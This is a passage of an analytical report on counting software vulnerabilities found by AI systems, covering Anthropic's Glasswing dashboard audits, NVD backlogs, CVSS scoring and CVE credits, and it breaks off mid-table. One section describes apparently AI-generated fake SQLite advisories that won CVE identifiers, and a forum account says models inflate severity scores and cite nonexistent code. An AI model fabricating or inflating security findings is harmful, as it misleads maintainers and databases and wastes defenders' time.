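The dashboard's findings come largely from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April to find and fix flaws in widely used software with Mythos Preview. Garrity has compared the dashboard's totals with its individual entries several times since the dashboard launched. His July figures are from *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

| Audit | What Garrity could trace | Anthropic's totals at the time |
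| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 27 entries marked fixed | 97 patched, 88 of them with an identifier |
| July | 126 published CVE identifiers | 23,019 candidates |
| September | 202 entries marked fixed | 421 patched, 462 identifiers |
| November | 217 entries marked fixed | 629 patched, 733 identifiers |

According to Garrity, the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries in late July, and more than 150 findings were past their deadline. A reader who relied on it that summer would have seen no progress, even though maintainers were fixing flaws and publishing records.

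Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the audits point by point, but its definitions explain part of the gap. A recently patched flaw may not yet have a public entry, so the entries should lag behind the totals. But the 421 patches that Anthropic reported in September had all shipped by the 8th, so the usual 45-day wait had ended before 2 November, and the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed. Either Anthropic extended many of the waits or it hadn't kept the entries up to date.

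Poor upkeep is also the more likely reason for the mismatches Garrity found within the dashboard in September. Its separate list of CVE identifiers had 70 entries, but its main ledger had 82. For GHSA identifiers, the figures were 49 and 77. Anthropic has since filled some gaps. CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic publicised in April, was missing from the ledger when Garrity looked for it in June, but it was on the November list.

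VulnCheck's harshest conclusions are stronger than the numbers justify. Garrity called 217 fixes from 37,966 findings "a staggering failure", but most of those findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had received. Maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported. He also wrote that only 15 more flaws had been fixed since September, but Anthropic's total rose by 208 in that time.

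Garrity also misread the duplicates. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November (VulnCheck gives both 1,654 and 1,670), and he took this as confirmation that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. Bugs that outsiders already knew about get other labels.

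The duplicates show that findings are an unreliable unit for counting flaws. They made up more than a fifth of the 7,349 ledger entries, and Anthropic says it had already reported many of them to maintainers as separate flaws. In November it stopped counting the duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, and its total of reported flaws fell below the October figure. A CVE identifier is a better unit in this respect because duplicate reports of a flaw share one.

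### Anthropic as an issuer

*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Until then, its findings got CVE identifiers only if the maintainer or another issuer assigned or requested them.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial of AI companies as CNAs. It names no participants, so it isn't clear that its terms bind Anthropic. A company in the trial may not assign an identifier to a flaw if the supplier is itself a CNA, which rules out the Linux kernel, curl and Firefox. Otherwise, the company must let the supplier choose an issuer, and may assign the identifier itself if nobody else has done so after 72 hours.

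Two of the trial's other terms affect the count in opposite ways. Every flaw that a participant makes public and that meets the programme's criteria should get an identifier, however minor. That would sharply raise p for small projects whose maintainers fix bugs without any paperwork. But participants must validate findings with human reviewers, and must not assign identifiers to flaws that can only be reached in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. This is stricter than the general rule, which favours assigning an identifier when in doubt.

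The new status had no obvious effect in its first three months. On 2 November Anthropic still wrote that it left advisories to the maintainers' discretion, and CVE identifiers made up less than a third of its 733. If Anthropic starts assigning CVE identifiers itself, its count will rise even if its models don't improve. As with AISLE, the same company would then find the flaws and issue the identifiers.

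### Flaws fixed before release, and bugs with other numbers

In November 2024, Google's researchers announced that Big Sleep, the AI agent later credited in Chrome's release notes, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. They called it the first public example of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. The SQLite developers had fixed it in October, on the day they received the report and before the flawed code appeared in an official release. The flaw has no CVE identifier, so a count of Big Sleep's CVEs leaves it out.

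Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, which became CVE-2025-6965. Unlike the first, this flaw was in released versions. As companies scan code earlier, more of the flaws they find will be in unreleased code, like the first one.

Other flaws get an identifier from a different database. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, keeps its bugs in its own tracker. Those that look like vulnerabilities also go into OSV, a Google database with its own identifiers. They get a CVE identifier only if someone requests one, and often there is little reason to if the project fixes the crash within days. In November 2024 Google announced that fuzzing programs written or improved by AI had found 26 new vulnerabilities through OSS-Fuzz. It highlighted a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did get a CVE identifier, CVE-2024-9143.

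Adding the other lists to a CVE count would include many of the missing flaws, but it would also introduce the double counting seen on Anthropic's dashboard, because the same bug could appear under an OSV, a GHSA and a CVE identifier. The lists also have different thresholds, since OSS-Fuzz can automatically classify a crash as a likely vulnerability without a maintainer's judgement.

### How many open-source security fixes have no identifier

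Researchers had tried to measure this gap before AI systems were finding many flaws. In 2019 Serena Ponta and colleagues at the software company SAP published a hand-checked dataset of 624 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 205 open-source Java projects that SAP used. They collected the vulnerabilities from the NVD and by monitoring the projects' own web pages, and traced each one to the commits that fixed it. Twenty-nine of the vulnerabilities (4.6%) had no CVE identifier, and another 46 had one but weren't yet in the NVD.

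The 4.6% is best read as a minimum. The SAP team could include only disclosed vulnerabilities, so the sample would miss any flaw that a maintainer fixed without mentioning it anywhere. The projects were also in use at a large company and probably had more careful maintainers than most.

Xinda Wang and colleagues at George Mason University looked for silent fixes directly. Their PatchDB dataset, published in 2021, began with about 4,000 security fixes in C and C++ projects that the NVD linked to. They then searched GitHub for similar commits, checked the candidates by hand, and found about 8,000 more security fixes. The NVD's links had led to only about a third of the fixes in the dataset.

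That one-third share isn't an estimate for all open-source software. The researchers searched where they expected to find security fixes, and they could have found more by searching longer. Some of the 8,000 may belong to CVE records that lack a link to the commit. Still, the result suggests that fixes without a CVE identifier were common years before AI systems began to report flaws in large numbers. The two studies' results differ so widely because the SAP team started from disclosures and the PatchDB team from code.

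An AI system that reads code finds flaws whether or not anyone would have disclosed them, so its results should look more like PatchDB's than SAP's. In Anthropic's tally, 63% of patched flaws have no CVE identifier, which fits that expectation, though some of the identifiers may be late.

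## Identifiers for flaws that do not exist

A CVE count can also be too high, because some identifiers name flaws that never existed. The formula covers these with the term E. In late July 2026, a single GitHub account got identifiers from MITRE for a batch of invented flaws.

On 27 July MITRE began publishing records for supposed flaws in SQLite, the database engine that Big Sleep had searched. Two days later SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, warned users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that any new CVE against SQLite was probably fake. On 30 July the software company JFrog published *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), which traced the records to a newly created GitHub repository. Berger judged that 54 of the 55 advisories there were fabricated and one described a real bug.

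Not all 55 reached the CVE list, but Coopersmith (2026) wrote in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE had already published some of them. The repository also covered libraw, which reads digital camera photo files, and an audio library for small devices.

### How JFrog tested the claims

Berger examined six of the SQLite advisories in detail. All six alleged that the program kept using memory after releasing it.

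| Identifier | Score | What Berger found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | the function that supposedly misused the memory did not exist until 2025, long after the version named |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | the release that supposedly fixed the flaw made no change to the file in question |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | the cited lines were a comment and an unrelated request for memory |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | the function did not exist in the version named |
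| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | the cited lines were numbered 3555 and 3575, in a file of 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | the function takes different arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer straight after the release |

Berger also compiled the official releases in isolated containers and ran each advisory's sample attack with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports illegal uses of memory. None of the six caused a crash. Three ran as ordinary queries, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before they reached the code in question. Those three can't show that the code is safe, so the conclusion depends mostly on the reading of the source code.

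Several of the advisories name SQLite version 3.41 but describe code from newer versions, so the absence of that code from 3.41 doesn't rule out a flaw in a later release. Petr Khartskhaev, who handled the matter for the Linux distribution Fedora, checked for such a flaw for two of the identifiers in a bug ticket, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (Nair, 2026). Khartskhaev worked out that the line numbers matched version 3.53.4 and found no such error there either. Both identifiers also pointed to the same stretch of code, so even a real flaw there might have warranted only one identifier.

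Berger's total of 54 is harder to check than the six because the report doesn't discuss the remaining advisories individually, but others reached similar conclusions. Hipp knew of no valid advisory in a random sample, and the Linux distributor SUSE told him that Claude had classified many of the advisories as "fabricated".

It is less certain that an AI system invented the flaws. Berger ran the advisories through GPTZero, which estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but such detectors make mistakes, and a person can use AI to write up a real flaw. AI is still the most likely explanation, because citing real functions in the wrong version is a typical language-model error. None of these sources identifies the model or the person behind the account.

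### Why MITRE accepted them

MITRE had reserved at least two of the CVE numbers on 7 June, seven weeks before it began publishing. According to Berger, MITRE's public form doesn't verify the requester's identity, and no later step requires anyone to reproduce the bug. The evidence was the requester's own GitHub page, which met the requirement for a public page because the rules don't require anyone else to have written or checked it.

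Hipp said that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers. The CVE Program's rules at the time only recommended notifying the supplier, although another participant in the discussion thought they required it. The rules also let a CNA of last resort skip this step for suppliers that are not CNAs themselves, such as SQLite. When someone suggested applying to become a CNA, Hipp replied, "I think I have enough process in my life already".

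Coopersmith explained that issuers who assign identifiers for flaws in other people's software work on an "honor system", because they often lack the money, software or information to test a claim. Daniel Larson of CISA described the same problem at the CVE Program's July forum. If a public claim falls outside every other issuer's scope, a CNA of last resort has to decide on incomplete information while an overloaded supplier struggles to answer. When in doubt, the CNA should assign an identifier.

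This defence is only partly convincing. Khartskhaev dismissed the two reports less than five hours after the Fedora ticket was opened. Checking whether a file has a line 3555 takes minutes and requires no knowledge of SQLite. Asking the developers would probably have stopped the whole batch.

### The scores, and the withdrawal

The records spread quickly because other databases copy the CVE list automatically. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported that one flaw "still scored a perfect 10". Red Hat, a Linux company, had given it that score and lowered it to 7.6 by the next day. The highest score in Berger's table is 9.8. Berger wrote that the NVD had flagged the flaws as critical and that CISA agreed. But on 28 July, NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) still had no assessment by NVD staff and took its weakness type from CISA, so CISA may have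 scored the record first.

Restricting a count to severe flaws would not have helped, because three of the six that Berger tested were rated critical and the other three high.

According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51294* (2026), another record from the batch was published on 30 July, after Hipp's warning, and rejected the next day. Coopersmith wrote that MITRE seemed to have rejected "the whole lot" on 31 July. If that included the advisory with a real bug, the rejections also removed a genuine flaw from the count.

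In the French news report *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, Baba Aissa (2026) credited the withdrawal to Hipp's persistence and noted that the Dutch cybersecurity centre had also repeated the false warning. Hipp instead credited pressure from other people and said that MITRE ignores what SQLite's developers tell it.

Copies of the records remained available after the originals were withdrawn. In CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297* (2026), a page from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, SUSE's data still rated the flaw "important" on 1 August. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296* now explains that the flaw is fictitious, but the description above that explanation begins "A flaw was found in SQLite". A count based on a distributor's data may still include these identifiers.

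### Published while disputed

SQLite had trouble with CVE identifiers before language models wrote many reports. Amin's *Vulnerability inflation in infosec* quotes Hipp's reply to CVE-2023-36191, which an outsider obtained 20 days after the developers fixed the underlying bug. Hipp agreed that the bug was real but denied that it was a vulnerability, since SQLite printed an error message and stopped both before and after the fix. The curl project had a similar experience the same year, which led it to become a CNA. *Got a bogus CVE?*, a GitHub page that collects such cases, notes that anyone can request an identifier without contacting the maintainers, but adds that the process mostly works well.

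The older cases were arguments about whether a real bug mattered to security, and such arguments can go on indefinitely. An older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record with a disputed tag even when the claim did not prove that a vulnerability existed. The programme revised the policy in July 2025 because people found the process a "black box", according to *CVE Announce* (2025). Members of its Board have since disagreed about permanently disputed records, with some wanting a group with several perspectives to make a final decision and others preferring to show both sides on the record and let readers judge.

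runZero's audit covered 2023, 2024 and 2025. In this table, the figures for rejection after publication include records previously tagged as disputed.

| Year in the identifier | All records | Rejected before publication | Rejected after publication | Still disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 31,103 | 517 | 86 | 126 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 547 | 190 | 105 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 1,545 | 103 | 120 |

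Each year, issuers withdrew at most about 0.5% of the records they had published. That is a lower limit for E, because a false record is withdrawn only if someone notices it and pushes for its removal. The fake SQLite records lasted only four days because the program is famous and its developer was alert. An invented flaw in an abandoned router model might stay on the list permanently.

### Evidence on report quality

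The CVE Program held its forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July, when most of the fake records were still on the list. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described AI-assisted reports ranging from useful to fabricated, and warned that models tend to inflate severity when simply asked for a score. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, said some reports referred to files and functions that did not exist in the project. Ayala's team is building MINT, a tool that checks for such references before a maintainer spends time on a report. MINT might have caught most of the fake SQLite records.

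According to the CVE Program's summary of the survey at the forum, many participants saw more duplicates, more false positives and more ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Several added that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong reports now often looked professional. Polish is therefore no longer even weak evidence that a report's author did some work.

A "notable minority" disagreed, saying AI-assisted reports were improving, with clearer language, better sample attacks and findings that were easier to verify. A few saw a higher share of useful reports. The organisers suggested that teams with strong filters may receive better submissions than teams that accept reports from anyone. Reports to the kernel's security list and VulnCheck's reporting service also improved after an early wave of slop.

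The survey can't settle the question. Its organisers called it a beta test, its respondents had chosen to attend, and the summary doesn't give numbers for the comments on quality. Both views could also be true, because the average report can improve while the number of false ones grows.

Suppose an issuer received 100 reports a month last year, 60 of them false, and receives 1,000 a month this year, 300 of them false. It catches 95% of the false ones and assigns one identifier to each real flaw. Last year it would have issued 43 identifiers a month, three of them for flaws that don't exist. This year it would issue 715, 15 of them for nonexistent flaws. The number of such identifiers would be five times as large, but their share of the total would have fallen from 7% to 2%.

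### Rejected, disputed and duplicate records in a count

A count of the flaws an AI system found could treat these records as follows:

| Record | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| reserved, or rejected before publication | leave out |
| rejected because the flaw was not real | leave out, and report the number separately |
| rejected as a duplicate, or after a merger | leave out, but make sure the surviving identifier is in the count |
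| disputed by the supplier | give the total with and without it |
| disputed only over details, such as the affected versions | include |
| two published identifiers for one flaw | count once |

Rejected records are hard to sort because the same wording can describe an invented flaw or an honest mistake. The CVE list's explanation for CVE-2026-51297 is that "it was not a security issue", and SecuriTricks' *CVE-2025-51849* (2026) reproduces the same sentence for an unrelated record withdrawn in April 2026. According to ManKier's *cve-reject*, the manual page for a tool that issuers use, rejecting a published record also deletes the details that the issuer and others had added. An analyst counting how many of an AI system's identifiers were later withdrawn therefore needs a copy from before the withdrawal. The audit by runZero used the stored history of the CVE list on GitHub.

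The count also depends on which source the analyst uses, because some leave out rejected records. The NVD's search results do so, according to the status note that SecuriTricks copied, but the NVD data on CIRCL's page still include CVE-2026-51297, marked as rejected. For 2025, runZero's figures give 40,480 identifiers with the rejected ones and 38,832 without, a difference of about 4%.

A total can therefore shrink after someone has quoted it. Rejections barely affect the full list, but they can eliminate a small subset. A count of new SQLite identifiers would have looked alarming on 30 July, but most of those identifiers had been rejected by 1 August. A total can also grow, because CVE Program rules let an issuer split one record into several. Anyone who quotes a count should give the date and keep the list of identifiers, so that others can check which ones are still valid.

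## The National Vulnerability Database backlog, from 2024 to the 2026 cutback

People who quote CVE counts often narrow them, for example to the high-severity flaws that an AI system found in web browsers, which requires a severity rating and a product name for every record. The NVD supplied most of that data for free for almost two decades, but in February 2024 its analysts nearly stopped adding it. They never caught up, and on 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to cover every record.

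Issuers kept assigning identifiers throughout the backlog and after the cutback, so neither event is visible in a count of all identifiers. But a count of only the identifiers for severe vulnerabilities has discontinuities in 2024 and 2026.

### What the analysts add

The NVD's analysts are contractors. They add a severity score, weakness type, product list and relevant public references to a record, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Scoring severity and listing products take about 80% of their time.

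To score a flaw under CVSS version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions. Four are about the attack: whether it works over a network, how complicated it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three are about how much confidentiality, integrity and availability suffer. The last is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Each answer stands for a fixed number. For the three kinds of harm, the numbers are 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. If the damage doesn't spread, the formulas are:

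impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × network × complexity × account × victim

The score is the sum, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10, or zero if there is no impact.

Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over the internet (0.85), without special conditions (0.77) or an account (0.85), and can do limited harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact subscore is 3.37. If the victim doesn't have to do anything (0.85), the exploitability subscore is 3.89 and the final score is 7.3. If the victim has to click on something (0.62), the exploitability subscore is 2.84 and the final score is 6.3. "High" begins at 7.0, so this flaw enters a high-severity count only if the victim doesn't have to do anything.

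The product list takes the most work. NIST maintains the only dictionary of standard product names, and even large suppliers struggle to format their entries correctly, so analysts often redo them. If a record has no product list, someone who searches the NVD by standard product name won't find it, even though its CVE identifier exists.

### How the work stopped in 2024

On 13 February 2024, NIST announced in *NVD News* "some temporary delays in analysis efforts" while it set up a consortium to improve the database. Two months later, VandenBrink (2024) warned in *A Vuln is a Vuln* that vulnerabilities given identifiers after 12 February were stuck in the queue, even though issuers were still assigning identifiers as usual.

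On 25 April, NIST attributed the backlog to the growth of software, a corresponding rise in vulnerabilities, and "a change in interagency support". The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General later reported that CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million towards the database in the 2023 financial year, about half of the database's funding, and nothing in 2024. The analysts' contract also ran out in February. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor couldn't bid again, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the firm. NIST did not mention the lapsed contract in its 2024 notices.

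NIST's lawyers complained that the inspectors had left out a cut of about $20 million to the agency's laboratory budget. They also argued that the lapse had coincided with the widespread use of AI and a rapid rise in discovered vulnerabilities. The second argument is weak for 2024, because more submissions can lengthen a queue but can't bring processing nearly to a halt within a month. AI agents were also finding few flaws then: Google didn't announce Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw until that November. The Linux kernel project better explains some of the extra submissions. It became an issuer of CVE identifiers on the day of NIST's first notice and assigned thousands that year.

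On 29 May, NIST announced that it had hired a contractor, which it didn't name, and expected to clear the backlog by the end of the financial year in September. The inspectors calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. A fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November.

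On 13 November, NIST acknowledged that its target had been "optimistic". By then, analysts were handling all incoming records and had finished those in CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. NIST blamed the rest of the delay on data from other organisations, which arrived in a format its systems couldn't import efficiently.

Most of that outside data came from CISA. In May 2024 CISA had started a parallel project called Vulnrichment, which adds severity scores and weakness types to CVE records. It also listed affected products but stopped that December, partly because the lists took so long to prepare. The NVD began displaying CISA's scores under CISA's name in July 2024. But NIST didn't use them to finish records until March 2025, because the NVD's internal system would have credited them to NIST's own analysts.

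The two agencies used the same contractor, and the inspectors counted at least 21,000 pieces of work duplicated by the end of 2025. A flaw could therefore have two federal scores while thousands of others had none.

### Why NIST never caught up

By March 2025 the analysts were working at roughly their old pace, but submissions had risen 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing, according to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database*. In April NIST deferred updates to records from before 2018. In June it adopted a "gap-filling" approach, under which analysts would no longer score a flaw that somebody else had already scored. NIST didn't write this into policy, and the inspectors found that analysts were still rescoring some flaws in December.

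runZero's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026) puts the NVD's capacity at about 30,000 records a year, but NIST says it enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. The figures are easier to reconcile than they look. If 42,000 is 45% above the previous record, that record was about 29,000, so runZero's estimate fits the years before 2025. Some of the improvement in 2025 may have come from gap-filling, since a record takes less work if someone else has already scored it.

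Processing 42,000 records did not stop the backlog from growing. The inspectors put it at about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 and more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. They counted from the NVD's data feeds rather than its public dashboard, where two fields were wrong from at least March to July 2025.

### The cutback of 15 April 2026

NIST (2026) conceded in its announcement of 15 April that it had been unable to clear the backlog. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier, and the programme had only 21 analysts, according to Just Security (2026). From that day, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, NIST would give priority to flaws in three groups:

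- those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as an executive order from 2021 defines it

Everything else stays in the database with the label "not scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask for an analysis, which it will provide if it has time. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own score to records that already had one from the issuer.

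The definition of critical software includes programs that run with elevated privileges or have direct access to a network. The Linux kernel should qualify, but a sample application from a tutorial site probably won't. NIST could therefore publish very different amounts of data about the vulnerabilities found by two AI systems with the same number of identifiers, depending on what software each system searched.

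The number of records waiting for analysis fell by 90% overnight. Jericho (2026), in *NVD Gives Up*, copied the figures from the NVD's dashboard on both days:

| Status | 14 April | 15 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| waiting for analysis | 32,495 | 3,255 |
| analysis under way | 1,042 | 823 |
| deferred (14 April) or not scheduled (15 April) | 94,546 | 123,755 |

NIST hadn't analysed these records. It had moved every backlogged record published before 1 March 2026 into the "not scheduled" group.

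Of the 123,755 records, 94,546 were deferred. According to NIST's announcement, most of these had already been enriched once and were only waiting for an update, and NIST planned to move them to another category in batches over two weeks. The drop of 19,969 on 16 April, which Jericho couldn't explain, looks like the first batch. The remaining 29,000 or so, less than a quarter of the total, left the queue without any analysis. Jericho had counted all 123,755 as more than two years' worth of disclosures that NIST had abandoned.

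Jericho also argued that NIST couldn't know what software the government uses, because a queue of 3,255 records was far too short to cover it all. The queue's length isn't evidence of this, because NIST had just removed all the older records, whatever software they concerned. But it is fair to doubt that NIST has a complete list, since many agencies couldn't produce one for themselves.

Jericho's criticism of the first group is stronger. CISA's catalogue had 1,559 entries that week, while the commercial firm Flashpoint, which runs VulnDB, listed more than 7,000 exploited vulnerabilities. Over 800 exploited flaws had no CVE identifier. Between February 2024 and December 2025, NIST also took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 CISA entries that the inspectors checked.

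A US law directs NIST to assign severity metrics to vulnerabilities in open-source software, the source of much of the AI-found total. NIST's lawyers told the inspectors that scoring was therefore compulsory. In technical comments on the same draft, NIST wrote that the law might not require it to score every flaw independently when others had already done so. Only the second reading fits the cutback, though it leaves open who must score an open-source flaw that nobody else has scored.

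### What the backlog does to a count

No term in the formula for the count depends on the NVD, so the total would have been the same without any NVD analysts. The NVD directly affected a plain count only for six days in May 2024, when it couldn't read records in a new CVE format. A total taken from the NVD that week would have been too low.

A count of high-severity identifiers has two extra factors:

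C_high = C × s × h

Here C is the number of identifiers, s is the share of them that have a score, and h is the share of scored identifiers that rate high. The backlog reduced s. These figures show how many records NIST had not analysed:

| Date | Records without a NIST analysis | As a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mid-2024 | more than 11,400 | over 90% of those published since February |
| end of 2025 | more than 27,000 | roughly a third of identifiers dated 2024 or 2025 |
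| 14 April 2026 | 33,537 | about 10% of the whole database |
| 15 April 2026 | about 33,300, most no longer scheduled | about 10% of the whole database |

The first row comes from *From Description to Score* (2025). Just Security gives a lower peak for 2024, three-quarters of submitted records, possibly because it counts over a different period. The share for the end of 2025 is an estimate, calculated by dividing the inspectors' backlog by the roughly 77,000 identifiers in runZero's audit that were dated 2024 or 2025 and not rejected. This calculation is based on the assumption that nearly all the waiting records came from those two years.

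From June 2025, the share of records without a NIST *score* must be higher than the table shows, because an analyst could finish a record and leave the score to someone else. This creates a third, smaller break between the two large ones.

The following example shows how much the missing scores can distort a trend. It assumes that an AI system's finds always have the same mix of severities and that NIST would rate 40% of them high if it scored them all. The 20% for 2026 is also an assumption.

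| Quarter | Identifiers | Share with a NIST score | High-severity count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| late 2023 | 100 | 100% | 40 |
| spring 2024 | 100 | 10% | 4 |
| summer 2026 | 400 | 20% | 32 |

The system's output quadruples, but its high-severity count falls by a fifth. Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the system had run out of serious bugs to find.

In practice h would also change, because NIST scores the most dangerous flaws first. Severe flaws would make up a larger share of the scored records than of the unscored ones, so the system's finds would seem to be getting more severe on average. The spring 2024 figure would also depend on when someone looked it up, because NIST has since processed part of that backlog.

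Two other changes in 2026 could mislead an analyst who relied on the NVD's data. In April NIST found that a calculation error had inflated the scores of about 4,500 records, or 19% of those scored under the newer CVSS version 4.0. It corrected them on 28 April, so a count of severe flaws could fall between early April and May without anyone reassessing a flaw. On 17 June it added new data to about 95% of all records, which reset their "last modified" dates, so a chart by modification date would show most records on that day.

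The June update restored some of what the backlog had removed. The NVD now includes the issuer's list of affected products from the CVE record and CISA's assessments of how urgently each flaw needs attention. An analyst can use the issuer's list to look for all flaws in, say, Firefox, although suppliers don't all write product names the same way.

### Scores from other sources

When a CVE has no NIST score, the obvious substitute is the score from the CNA that issued it. As of August 2025, nearly 80% of CNAs included scores in their submissions, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, and CISA scored flaws for those that didn't. Because the 80% is a share of CNAs, regardless of how many flaws each one numbers, the share of records with a score could be quite different.

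Filling the gaps this way brings s back up, but it changes who decides h. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2023-7063, which the WordPress specialist Wordfence and the NVD rated at different severity levels because they disagreed about whether the attack required the victim to act. It also found cases where one issuer gave different scores to flaws with the same description.

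To test how consistent scoring is, the inspectors had two of three in-house specialists independently score each of 72 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. Of the 69 vulnerabilities the inspectors could analyse, the two specialists gave identical answers to all eight questions for only eight, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

This is a strict test, because two people can disagree on one answer and still reach the same severity level. If the specialists had agreed on each question independently 76% of the time, they would have matched on all eight in 0.76⁸, or about 11%, of cases. NIST objected that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score. Still, 76% agreement per question is low when one answer can move a flaw from medium to high. *From Description to Score* cites a finding that 68% of participants changed their ratings when they scored the same vulnerabilities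 again.

NIST told the inspectors that issuers' scores might also be biased, but provided no evidence of this. A supplier might prefer a low score for its own product, while a security company might prefer a high one for another company's.

Greg Kroah-Hartman goes further and objects to all scores made without knowledge of the particular system. For example, a bug that lets an ordinary user trigger one of the kernel's internal warnings has a CVSS score of 5.5 on a machine set to stop at any warning, but 0 on a machine with the usual setting. Any single published score will be wrong for one of the two.

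Kroah-Hartman is right that an administrator can't judge the danger to a particular server from a general score. CVSS lets owners adjust a score for their own systems, but few people who count CVE identifiers could do that for billions of machines.

The scores can be wrong for some machines and still support a count over time, as long as the errors are consistent from year to year. NIST made a similar point in defence of its analysts, who scored every supplier's flaws by one method and from public information, so that people could compare them. NIST gave up that comparability with the cutback. A high rating from 2023 was usually NIST's judgement, whereas one from late 2026 may be the issuer's or CISA's.

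A chart of high-severity vulnerabilities found by AI can still be useful if it takes all its scores from one source and reports how many identifiers that source did not score. Even this is difficult for the kernel, because the reviewers refuse to put much trust in scores.

### The 2026 consultation

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. It asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough when AI does much of the work, questions that ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) highlighted for the standards community. It also asked which tasks AI could take over and which should stay under human review, as TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* reported. Comments closed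 on 13 October.

*The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek for the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system, of which the NVD is one part. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, argued that the programmes through which organisations accept reports of flaws should be part of the solution.

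Tod Beardsley, a CVE Board member who used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, wrote on runZero's blog while the consultation was open that people could tell NIST whether it should keep enriching records at all. CISA already does most of the same work. Beardsley didn't settle the question but suggested that having two agencies do the work might be a good hedge against the next funding problem, as CISA has had a funding scare of its own. The inspectors had called the overlap a waste of about $200,000. The overlap clearly helps people who study the counts, because two scores for the same flaw show how far scorers disagree.

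NIST is also building an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST scheduled a talk for 17 September on the tool's design, development problems and early results (NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026)). GCVE (2026), an alternative vulnerability database, already offers automatic severity estimates for flaws that no person has scored. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) tests whether small models can work out all eight CVSS answers and the weakness type from the description alone.

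A single model could score every record since 1999 in the same way, which would repair the series better than any mixture of human scorers. But the models learn from past human scores, which disagree with each other and which the NVD sometimes revises. A model that reads only descriptions is also limited by what issuers write. Firefox 150's three roll-up identifiers cover 316 bugs with ratings from low to high, but their descriptions are almost the same, so they would get almost the same score. The invented SQLite flaws had detailed descriptions, and a model would probably have rated them as severe.

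## Searching CVE records for AI credits

Counting an AI system's CVE identifiers requires deciding which ones belong to it. NVD records can't be used for this because they have no field for who found a flaw. In *Never Emitted*, Syed (2026) checked the NVD's copies of 43 CVE records that named their finders, and none of the names appeared.

The original CVE record has a field for credits. Analysts usually search it for words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI", and sometimes add lists that companies keep of their own finds. The count depends heavily on which words the analyst accepts and which issuers fill in the field.

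### What people write in the credit field

A CVE record can contain several credits, each with an optional type. According to lmodel's *Enum*, an unofficial rendering of the record format, the types include finder, reporter, analyst, coordinator, sponsor and several for people who prepare or check the fix. Another type, "tool", covers anything used to discover or identify the vulnerability. The credit is free text of up to 4,096 characters, as lmodel shows.

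If everyone who used an AI system listed it as a tool, a search would take seconds. In practice, people mention the system wherever they like, or not at all. The records and credits below would each give a different result:

| Record or credit | Names a model? | Names an AI company? | What it reveals about AI's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
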